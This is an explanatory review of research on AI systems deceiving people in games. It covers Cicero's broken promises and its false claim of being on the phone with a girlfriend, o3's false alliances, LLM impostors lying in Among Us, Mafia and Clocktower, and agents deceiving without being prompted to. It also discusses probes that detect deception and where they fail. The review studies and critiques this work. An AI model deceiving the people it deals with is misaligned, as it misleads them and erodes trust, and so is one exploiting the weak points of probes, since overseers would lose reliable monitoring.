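Cicero has a planning module and a language model. The planning module predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and picks a good move for Cicero. The module learned to value positions through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. The language model writes the messages. An "intent" connects the two by listing the moves planned for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If Cicero is playing Italy and the intent has it entering Bulgaria with Austria's support, the language model might ask Austria for that support.

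To train the language model, the researchers needed an intent for every message in the old games. The moves players actually made were an unreliable guide, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans later in the turn. So the researchers trained another model to predict moves from conversation, using only turns in which an automatic lie detector judged that the player had told the truth about their orders. This model then labelled each message without seeing the ones that followed. In a small test, 97% of its labels matched what the message said.

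This method labelled dishonest messages as if their senders had meant them. If a player in an old game promised to support Belgium and then attacked it, the label would still be "support Belgium". The language model therefore learned to promise support when the plan was to give support, even though some of the people it imitated had been lying. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but only the labelling model was trained on that subset.

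During a game, the language model received the move that Cicero intended to play that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues say this makes Cicero as honest as possible but risks telling a victim where the attack will come. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intended move or were strategically poor. Removing strategically poor messages can stop Cicero from announcing an attack, but it doesn't make Cicero say anything false.

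These precautions have three gaps. First, the planned moves for later turns came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year did not reflect Cicero's own plans. Second, Cicero made a new plan each time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one, regardless of what it had said earlier. Third, the language model's messages did not always match the plan it was given. In ratings of message quality, 93% of messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% from a version that was given the board position but not the plan.

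Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, without telling the other players that it was a program. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero to send messages that matched its plans at the time, and one of them, Mike Lewis, said publicly that it would never intentionally backstab. On this account, Cicero broke promises because its plans changed after it made them. Park and colleagues went through the game records and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar", giving three kinds of example.

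Cicero broke agreements with other players. As France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, as Austria, it attacked Russia after they had agreed not to fight. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.

Replanning can explain both cases, and it also shows how a program can learn to betray without being instructed to. Suppose Cicero promises England peace, and the promise is sincere in the sense that it matches Cicero's current plan. The planning module takes the conversation into account, so it now predicts that England will move its fleets elsewhere. That makes attacking England a better move than it was before the promise, and the next plan may include an attack. The attack would exploit the trust that the promise created. Calling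 it unintentional would be a stretch, since the planning module would choose it because it predicts England will be exposed.

The second example is harder to explain by a change of plan. Cicero, again playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anybody invaded. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to invade. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because the plan to betray England came before the promise.

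The order of events is strong evidence that Cicero misled England, but it does not show that the plan produced the promise. An intent is a list of moves, so it cannot express a conditional promise such as "I will help if someone invades." The language model could have written the promise because people in that position usually do, or the message could have been one of those that failed to follow the plan. Comparing the message with the intent Cicero was using at the time would show whether the two conflicted.

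In the third example, Cicero's connection failed for ten minutes, and when it returned, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents cover only moves on the board, so none of the precautions for honesty applied to this answer. The language model was imitating what a person might say. The answer was false and, although it wasn't part of a plan, it may have helped Cicero pass as a person.

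Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whether or not the program has beliefs of its own. Cicero deceived people by that standard. Showing that it lied in the stricter sense would require evidence that its messages contradicted its plan at the time it sent them.

### Cicero's promises in later games

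In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people knew that some of the other players were Cicero. The promise detector also checked the messages that Cicero sent:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

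Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but this depends on measuring deception per message, and Cicero sends far more messages. It filled 99 player slots and sent about 205 messages from each, while people filled 69 and sent about 107 from each. Per slot, the detector found nearly the same number of broken promises, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. Only about half of the detector's findings are genuine, so the true per-message gap might be smaller or larger if the detector makes more mistakes on one group's messages.

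Park and colleagues are right that Cicero broke promises to people, but in these games it did so no more often than people did. The results do not show whether Cicero planned to break them. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion. The promise detector does not use those intents, so it cannot distinguish a planned lie from a later change of mind.

They also found reasons to doubt that deception makes Cicero strong. It won 20 of the 24 games but was bad at persuading people. When it suggested a move that a person had not already planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, about half the rate at which people persuaded each other. People also suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

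In another 180 games, played without people, some copies of Cicero could exchange messages and others could not. Those that could discuss moves finished with only about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than those that sent random old messages. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's tactics seem to account for most of its success, although copies of the same program may gain less from talking to each other than strangers do.

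Cicero's judgement of positions can also help potential victims spot deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model, which scores the outcome of a move, to pick out proposals that are likely to be deceptive. The idea is that a successful deception benefits one player at the other's expense, so a player can check a friendly offer by asking who would gain from it.

### Language models at the Diplomacy board

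General-purpose language models now play Diplomacy without the thousands of human games and separate planning module that Cicero needed. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues report results from software they built to describe the board in text and turn a model's replies into messages and orders. In the games they analysed, language models played one another.

The models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral, and they broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than to others. These figures are shares of promises, so they aren't directly comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promises.

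Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand what they give up by keeping each kind of promise. A simpler possibility is that the models lose track of the board. A model that did so would break many promises of support and few of neutrality, without intending to deceive anybody, because a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires one exact order, naming the right unit and destination. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking what the model was planning when it made the promise.

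A series of games broadcast in 2025 used the same software, again without human players. According to Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, the models that did best learned to lie and betray. Xataka On reported that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray others even when this meant certain defeat. Comparing two models cannot show that deception causes success, because o3 may also have been the better tactician. Both models are now well behind the best.

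Unlike Cicero, a language-model agent can write down its plan before it speaks, so researchers can look for premeditation directly. *When Agents Lie* does this in simpler repeated games, where language models announce what they will do and then choose. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan, so a change of mind explains very few of them. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Premeditation here therefore shows how a model behaves in a particular game rather than its general character.

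In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues question whether even this much comes from the models, since an agent that has to write a private plan and then make a public announcement may take the format as a cue to deceive. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation, let them talk freely, and didn't mention deception or strategy in the instructions. Agents whose goals fully agreed still sent deceptive messages 28.65% of the time, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. The agents therefore didn't need to be prompted to deceive. But a program that learned to bluff from regret would show the opposite pattern, because agents with the same goals have nothing to gain from misleading each other. This suggests that these language models mislead for reasons other than winning.

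## How do language models deceive in hidden-role games, and what gives them away?

A language model playing a werewolf or an impostor has to mislead the other players to survive. In nearly all the games below, language models played only with one another. People took part in 20 games of Werewolf, one per game, and in an older set of Mafia games that researchers used for comparison.

### From the secret role to the vote

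Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text games of Among Us in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. In the game, a few impostors try to kill the crewmates in secret. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and vote.

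On each turn, the program sends the model the rules, its secret role, what its character can see and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with a short summary of recent events, its private reasoning and its chosen action. During a meeting, the only permitted action is to speak. After three rounds of messages, which everyone reads, each player votes in private. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and the program reveals that player's role. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) added a step to their games of Mafia, repeatedly asking each agent whether it wanted to speak or wait, so that the talk would flow more like a human chat.

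Language models can deceive without being told to lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave models only the rules and aim of *Among Us*, and the impostors came up with their own deceptions. The models chose these lies freely, although an impostor who wants to win can hardly avoid misleading others.

Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes more elaborate play in Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which each player has a special power. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone every night. The good players win by executing the Demon. In one game, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and copies of the older Claude Opus 4.6 played the good team. One evil player's turn went like this:

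| Stage | Private or public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Private | She would become the new Demon if the old one died |
| Transcript | Public | The good players had worked out that Jules was the Demon. Harper said he was the Saint, a good player whose execution would make the evil team win at once |
| Reasoning | Private | She saw that Jules's execution would make her the Demon and that the good players would have no way to know |
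| Message | Public | She called for Jules's death and added that if the game went on afterwards, Harper should die next |
| Vote | Public | The group condemned Jules, whose last words repeated the case against Harper |

Harper really was the Saint, and he had agreed to this plan because he expected the game to end with Jules. The accusation against Jules was true, but she used it to encourage the others to expect the same, even though she knew that the game would continue because of her.

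In another of Patel's games, copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power did not depend on staying alive suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed him, and one of them used a power to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won. The Demon's lie about being the Investigator succeeded with the help of a true accusation, so counting only false statements would miss most of what made these two plans effective.

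### Vague talk or outright lies?

In Milkowski and Weninger's games, language models deceived mostly by being vague. Another model, Gemini, sorted their deceptive statements into the three kinds that interpersonal deception theory distinguishes: stating something false, concealing relevant facts, and equivocating. It labelled 91.2% as equivocation and only 2.2% as false statements. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalizes open lies but leaves room for vagueness.

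A simpler explanation for the shortage of lies is that players rarely asserted facts, which would keep lies rare whatever their training. About 98% of all statements in meetings were directives, such as a suggestion to check a certain room, and a suggestion is neither true nor false. Even the impostors asserted facts in only 1.7% of their statements.

The labels may also be wrong in places. One example of equivocation is a player who was near the storage room but "didn't really see what happened," which is a plain lie if that player was the killer. The classifier also labeled crewmates' statements as kinds of deception, though crewmates may be vague because they have nothing useful to say. Gemini agreed with people on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but when one label covers nine cases in ten, a judge can score well by choosing it nearly every time.

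Ahn and colleagues' version of Among Us in Minecraft gives almost the opposite result. Their judge model used the same three broad kinds, and its counts from 192 games add up to 4,492 verbal deceptions by impostors:

| Kind of verbal deception | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 2.2% | 91.8% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1.4% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 6.8% |
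| Unclassified or missing | 6.0% | None reported |

Part of the reversal comes from definitions. Ahn and colleagues count accusing someone else in reply to suspicion as a false statement, and this was the most common verbal deception. They also count hedged speech as concealment, but moving it to equivocation would raise equivocation's share only to 7.7%. The models were also different (GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B), and half of the impostor set-ups included a prompt that explained deceptive tactics with worked examples. Both studies used Among Us, so the basic game can't account for the gap. The finding that language models prefer equivocation to lies should therefore be limited to Llama 3.2 and one way of labelling deception.

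Milkowski and Weninger also report that deception rose under social pressure, citing a correlation of about 0.56 between the number of ejections in a game and the amount of equivocation. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so players say more of everything. The researchers note that deception grew with the overall amount of communication. To establish an effect of pressure, they would need to show that equivocation made up a larger share of what impostors said as suspicion grew.

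None of the three kinds of deception predicted who won. Impostors won most of the games, and won more often when there were more of them. Crewmates did better when they ejected more players, while the length and number of their discussions made almost no difference.

The models in Patel's games seem to be far more capable deceivers. He ran 386 games, each with one model playing the whole good team and another playing the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, that gap corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them.

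Patel tested all the models under the same rules, so his ratings are good evidence that newer models play Clocktower better. The ratings are weaker evidence about deception, because a model can also win by reasoning well on the good team. The rules may explain why the bluffs were so elaborate. Evil players in Clocktower can whisper to one another, and the special powers produce evidence that can make a false story look true. An impostor in Among Us, by contrast, may win just by killing quickly.

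The two accounts also differ in method. Milkowski and Weninger labelled single statements and averaged the results over 1,100 games, while Patel picked out games that impressed him and doesn't say what share of games included such plans. Milkowski and Weninger would probably have labelled the call to execute Jules and then Harper as just another directive. Improvement in the models probably explains part of the difference between the accounts, but to find out how much, the newest models would have to play Milkowski and Weninger's game, with a judge that follows a plan across several messages.

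### Winning, deceiving and moving

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried to measure deception directly with a rating they call Deception Elo. They ran 2,054 games of Among Us among 18 models, with five crewmates and two impostors in each. If an impostor's rating is *R*<sub>i</sub> and the crewmates' average is *R*<sub>c</sub>, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>).

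After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor with the same rating as its opponents gains 16 points for a win. A similar rating for crewmates is supposed to measure how well they detect deception.

Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the other models but about equally good as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI has improved models' ability to deceive more than their ability to detect deception. The models tested date from April 2025 or earlier. The ratings depend entirely on who won, but impostors could win by lasting until the time limit, and crewmates could win by finishing their tasks without identifying anybody.

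In Ahn and colleagues' 192 games, the crewmates won 105 times, 98 of them by finishing tasks and only seven by voting out the impostors. A detection rating based on those wins would mostly measure how fast the crewmates worked. Ahn and colleagues also compared 12 models over another 1,152 games and found that models that did well as impostors tended to do well as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. This doesn't support a general gap between models' ability to deceive and their ability to detect deception.

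Mirakhor (2026) separates the effect of a speech from the result of the game by asking agents what they believe at fixed points during a meeting. The benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games of Among Us. If a crewmate suspects an impostor before a speech and trusts that impostor afterwards, the speech may have worked, even if the impostor later loses.

Words are only part of an impostor's deception. Of the 23 deceptive acts that Ahn and colleagues listed, 11 involve movement or other physical actions. The researchers calculated how strongly the number of times an impostor team did each thing went with winning:

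| Act | Channel | Correlation with an impostor win |
|---|---|---|
| Killing when there are no witnesses | Movement | 0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | Movement | 0.41 |
| Leaving a body unreported | Movement | 0.27 |
| Turning the target's own words to use | Words | 0.21 |
| Accusing somebody in return | Words | 0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | Words | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a task | Movement | −0.07 |

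Ahn and colleagues conclude that movement contributes more to winning than talk. The acts at the top of the table are weak evidence for this, because only impostors who kill can kill unseen or run away afterwards, and impostors win by killing. The researchers concede that some of these acts may reflect skill at the game rather than deception.

Pretending to do a task is a clearer case of deception, since its only purpose is to look innocent. Across individual games, it had almost no relation to winning. But the three best impostors among the 12 models did it 12.6 times a game on average, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. Choosing models from the two ends of a ranking exaggerates such correlations, however, and six models are too few to rule out chance.

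The agents also needed help to move deceptively. Impostors killed nobody in ten games when they saw only what was in front of them, so every player in the main experiments received a full map with the others' last known positions. People playing Among Us have to remember where everyone was. The results may therefore overstate how well the models would stalk and hide without the map.

### Are models better deceivers than people?

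Kao and colleagues compared 35 games of Mafia among GPT-4o agents with 28 games among people, recorded for an earlier study. They removed the revealed roles from the transcripts and had another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, name the two players it thought were mafia. The table gives the share of transcripts in which it got at least one right:

| Transcript up to the end of | GPT-4o games | Human games |
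|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector also named both mafia players correctly more often in the human games (12.6% of the time) than in the models' games (8.1%). Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blend in better than people and so deceive more effectively.

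The difference is too small to support that conclusion. Over all the transcripts it is about six percentage points, and more than two of those points come from the human games having slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. A gap this size could easily be due to chance even if the 198 transcripts were independent, and they aren't, because each game appears once for every day it lasted.

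The two sets of games also differed in length and in how alike the players were. A GPT-4o game contained about 269 messages averaging 110 words, or nearly 30,000 words, while a human game contained about 73 messages averaging six words, or some 430 words. The detector did slightly worse on the GPT-4o games despite having almost 70 times as much text. This could mean that the models hid their roles well, or that most of the text was padding. All ten agents were also copies of the same model, so the mafia and the bystanders wrote alike, whereas a nervous or unusually quiet person may stand out in a human group.

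The detector used the bystanders' accusations as evidence, so it would do badly on games in which they argued poorly, even if the mafia lied no better. The detector was also a language model, and may have known more about how people play Mafia than about how GPT-4o plays it. Having people read both sets of transcripts would test this, though they would still be watching rather than playing.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, did put people at the table. Twelve people took part in games of Werewolf, each with one person and seven language models. Two of the eight players were werewolves. The researchers compared the results with games in which models filled all the seats:

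| Person's role | Games with a person | Person's team won | Same team won with models only (20 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the good team | 10 | 70% | 90% |
| Werewolf | 10 | 80% | 45% |

Werewolf teams did better with a person on them, which, taken at face value, suggests the opposite of what Kao and colleagues concluded. With so few games, chance could explain both differences. The human werewolf also had a model as a partner, so the win rate doesn't measure the person's skill alone. The games are even weaker evidence about whether models can fool people, because a person on the good team cast only one of eight votes.

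He and colleagues also argue that accommodating models hide better than assertive ones because they attract less attention. They scored each model with a questionnaire and varied which models played the werewolves. Teams of more assertive werewolves won 10% of their games in two set-ups, while more accommodating teams won 45% in two others. But the detailed results imply that the two most accommodating families of models, from Zhipu and ByteDance, played the werewolves in a further set-up and won only 20%. Which models played on the good team seems to have mattered at least as much as how assertive the werewolves were.

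Kao and colleagues mention earlier Werewolf games that also mixed people with agents but required players to speak in turn. The most useful next experiment would have several people play with a few models in secret roles, so that researchers could compare how often people vote out a lying model and a lying person in the same game.

### Do the words give a liar away?

In the Chinese Werewolf games that *Tells of a Lying Machine* analyses, some differences between werewolves and good players look like signs of lying but may have other causes. Special good players, such as the seer, have different things to talk about from werewolves, and some models write longer or more emphatic speeches than others. The paper therefore compares 1,394 statements by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers and adjusts for the model and the length of each statement.

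Werewolves still used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words. These effects are tiny. Certainty scores rose by 0.074 per 100 words, or about one extra dictionary match in every 1,350 words. The platform cut off each speech at 240 Chinese characters, so no listener could use this cue to judge a single speech.

Werewolves scored higher on emotional language, which at first seemed the clearest difference, but almost all of the effect came from the word *tai*, meaning "too". Without it, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 per 100 words. The word needn't express emotion, since a werewolf who calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" is questioning the evidence.

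Human raters distinguished werewolves from other players better than the word counts did. Three raters scored 392 statements without knowing who had made them. On a scale from 0 to 3, werewolves scored 0.42 higher for over-explaining and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. Five language models, given a single statement and a few labelled examples, identified the speaker's side correctly 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

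Such judges may not be recognizing lies. A simple program trained on short strings of characters separated the werewolf side from villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same method separated villagers from good players with special roles with 89.8% accuracy, even though both groups are on the good side. The differences in wording could therefore reflect a player's role rather than lying. Without human games for comparison, they also may not be specific to language models.

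A liar can also rewrite a statement to remove its telltale signs. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested this outside games. People and Llama 3.3 received short personal stories, some true and some false, and tried to make a lie-detecting program misjudge them. They had up to ten attempts and saw the program's verdict after each one. The analysis covers 223 people's attempts at a story and 278 by the model:

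| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The model's failure at the second task suggests that its success at the first did not come from great skill at lying. The program classified nearly all of its rewritten stories as true, whatever the model had been asked to do. Pfründer and colleagues find that people made targeted use of cues to deception, while the model made general changes that signal truth. The program may simply have classified polished prose as honest. If GPT-4-Turbo has a similar bias, it would also tend to overlook fluent GPT-4o players in Mafia. A liar could still benefit from using a language model to tidy up a story, whether or not the model understands what makes a lie convincing.

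### Reading the model's internal activity

The evil player who planned Harper's execution fully revealed her deception in her private reasoning, which anyone running the game could have read. But a model may not write down its real reasons, and some models write little before they answer. Researchers therefore also look for deception in the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes.

For each word or part of a word, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the activations are *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the score is

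*w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*,

where a high score means that the text is probably deceptive. To find the weights *w* and the constant *b*, researchers show the model examples labelled honest or deceptive and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built probes for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, using 5,120 activations from a middle layer. They trained one probe on data in which the model read answers to factual questions after an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and another on contrasting pairs of statements from earlier research. The second probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying on Among Us, even though neither training set included the game. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one,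 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The probe transferred impressively from simple questions to a game, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish an impostor's lies from the impostor's other statements. Crewmates almost never lied, so the deception label largely coincided with the impostor role. The prompt also included the model's role. A probe that detected the impostor role would therefore score almost as well as one that detected deception. A better test would compare true and false statements by the same impostor.

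Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, come closer to such a test. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, including games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software, and labelled each conversation by whether it contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. In one experiment, two models denied having a hidden goal in the same words, but only one was telling the truth. A more complex probe that reads several layers at once distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995, and it could not have relied on the wording.

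Even so, Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect known falsehoods and say they do not aim to catch misleading truths. That would be a serious gap in a hidden-role game, where players can use true statements to deceive. Both the accusation against Jules and the fake Investigator's accusation against a teammate were true.

A probe can also learn the wrong thing from its training examples. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography and reports that it detected lies about science and history perfectly. But every lie came after the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came after short, direct questions. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have recognized the invitation rather than the lies. To rule this out, researchers would have to train the probe on one way of prompting lies and test it on another.

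Another problem is that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss much of the deception when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on agents that used software tools under pressure, outside any game, and it scored 0.979 for outright falsification. When set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even at the 2% setting, an honest player who spoke 20 times would have about a one in three chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

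A probe can read the activations of a model other than the one that lied. In the same test, the researchers replayed transcripts produced by Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal activity, so whatever it detected must have been present in the text.

Merrill and Srivastava study when a language model playing Bluff settles on deceiving during its reasoning. They stop the reasoning after a given sentence, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it ends in a false claim. A sentence marks a commitment to deceive if it raises the share of false claims by more than 30 percentage points. For example, if 20% of the continuations are deceptive after one sentence and 70% after the next, the second sentence marks a commitment.

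They kept only positions from which the model had produced both an honest and a deceptive response. In Bluff this excludes forced lies, since the model had shown that it could make a true claim. They applied the same method to four other settings, such as selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of the deceptive responses contained a clear moment of commitment, where the chance of deception jumped sharply. This moment came, on average, a little over halfway through the reasoning. The other deceptive responses showed no such jump at any point examined.

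In an unfamiliar setting, programs that counted words and word pairs in the reasoning predicted these moments barely better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.544. Programs that used the model's raw activations scored 0.645 to 0.714, and adding information about which earlier words the model was attending to raised the best score to 0.755. These scores are far below the near-perfect ones for Among Us, but the task is harder because the program has to spot the turning point before the response is finished, in a kind of situation absent from its training.

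Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether the internal signals help cause the deception. They identified a small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and replaced their activity at the moment of commitment with activity from an honest continuation. In Bluff, this made the deceptive sentence 45% to 75% less likely. The same heads mattered in the other four settings. When the researchers briefly pushed one model towards honesty as it wrote, the share of deceptive responses fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. In Among Us, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two internal features that detected deception well, but they could not use them to make the model lie less.

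## Do people notice when a robot deceives them in a game, and how do they react?

A person playing against a robot or an animated character can consider its face and voice as well as its words. In *Catch me if you can*, Rehm and André (2005) gave an animated character called Greta slight facial signs of lying and tested whether people used them.

### A telltale smile

Greta had an ordinary smile and "masking" smiles, in which traces of disgust, anger, sadness or fear showed through and one side of the face moved more than the other. Rehm and André modelled the masking smiles on Ekman's studies of people who smile to hide another feeling.

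In a first experiment, which did not involve a game, 29 students watched two versions of Greta praise ten films. One version smiled normally and the other used masking smiles. Many students saw no difference, but 43% found the normal version more credible, while only 14% found the masking version more credible. This gap was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the students could not say what had made them uneasy.

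The second experiment used a dice game with almost the same rules as Mia. Greta appeared on a wall between two human players. Twenty-four students played in pairs, half of them against a Greta with masking smiles and half against one without. Each pair played for two 12-minute periods and swapped places in between, so everyone had a turn at judging Greta's announcements. The researchers warned the players that Greta might not hide its emotions perfectly, but didn't tell them what to look for. They offered five euros for beating it.

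The signs made no difference overall. Players caught 72% of the lies when Greta's face showed signs of lying and 73% when it did not, which works out at about 16 of 22 lies and 14 of 19. In both versions, 54% of their accusations seem to have been wrong. (This is a share of accusations, so it is not comparable with the rate at which the robot wrongly challenged Ana's true claims.)

Players seem to have judged mainly by the dice. They caught none of the few lies about low rolls, which are easy to equal or beat, and around 80% of the other lies. The face might matter most for middling rolls, where the odds are less helpful. Players caught 70% of lies about these rolls when the face showed the signs and 53% when it didn't, but there were so few lies that the difference could easily be due to chance.

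Videos showed that players looked at Greta during about two-thirds of its announcements, so they had the chance to see the signs of deceit. Some listened for signs instead, although Greta's lines were recorded by a person and the researchers had not designed the voice to reveal deceit. One player remarked that an announcement "sounded like a lie", and players also took scripted slips of the tongue, such as "I have 62, ehh 63", as evidence of lying.

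Players rated the two versions of Greta about equally. All 24 called the experience enjoyable, though ten also found it monotonous, and many complained about repeated phrases. These ratings suggest that the signs of lying did not bother players. They provide little evidence about the effect of lying itself, because both versions lied.

### A mistake or a cheat?

Everyone in the dice game expected lies. When a robot is supposed to follow the rules, a player has to notice that a call is false and then decide whether the robot made it on purpose. Short, Hart and colleagues showed in 2010 that people can notice a false call without concluding that it was deliberate.

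In one experiment, a humanoid robot called Nico played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with each participant. Hart describes the three versions in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, a lecture for students. In one, Nico played fairly. In another, it declared itself the winner of three rounds that it had lost or tied. In the third, it did the same but also changed its hand to the winning gesture. A hidden person controlled the robot throughout.

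Seventy-three students took part in the experiment with the robot Nico, according to *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi of 16 studies of robots that deceive people. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether anything about Nico's behaviour had seemed unusual, and counted the active and passive verbs in their answers to measure how much intention they saw in it. Students who had seen Nico change its gesture usually described deliberate cheating and used more active verbs. Those who had only heard the false announcement more often described a mistake or a flaw in the program.

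The difference makes sense because a robot that announces the wrong winner may have misread the other player's hand, and most people know that machines make such errors. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when a robot swaps rock for paper just after losing.

A later experiment by Litoiu and colleagues supports this reading. Their robot changed its gesture to win in some versions and to lose or tie in others. People were more likely to treat it as an agent, meaning something that acts on purpose, when it cheated to win. The movement was much the same in every version, so people must have considered who gained. Litoiu and colleagues proposed that humans have an evolved "cheating detector", but people may also be quicker to look for someone to blame when they lose.

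Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, tested a third explanation, that any breach of good manners makes a robot seem more like an agent. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a Nao, again under hidden human control. Twice in the middle of the game, after losing a round, the robot did one of four things: it changed its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player, or paused to stretch its hand. Each participant saw only one of these. The researchers then worked out what share of all the words a person spoke during the game fell in those two rounds:

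| What the robot did | Share of the person's words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35% |
| Insulted the player | 15% |
| Swore | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

Stretching in two of the 30 rounds prompted no extra talk, but cheating prompted a good deal. Cheating also produced more anger, confusion and surprise, whereas people mostly found the swearing and insults funny. Players rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than any of the others.

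In their written answers, people described the cheating robot as an agent more often than the stretching one. Yasuda and colleagues take this as a sign that cheating is distinctive. But the cheating robot did not differ significantly from the swearing or insulting ones on this measure, and groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

A robot can also make false calls that hardly anyone notices. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) had a robot announce the winner of each round of whack-a-mole. It sometimes secretly evened out the results by giving the win to whoever had lost most often among the players who responded within half a second, or within one second in another version. People could not easily tell who had been quickest, so they had little to check the announcement against.

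According to Esposito and colleagues, the 24 students who played struggled to tell the honest robot referee from the dishonest one. Those who met the honest version first became more suspicious when it began to even out the wins, and their trust fell. Those who met the dishonest version first did not become more suspicious when it turned honest, and their trust rose. The suspicious players also tended to agree that the robot was malfunctioning, so they may not have suspected a trick.

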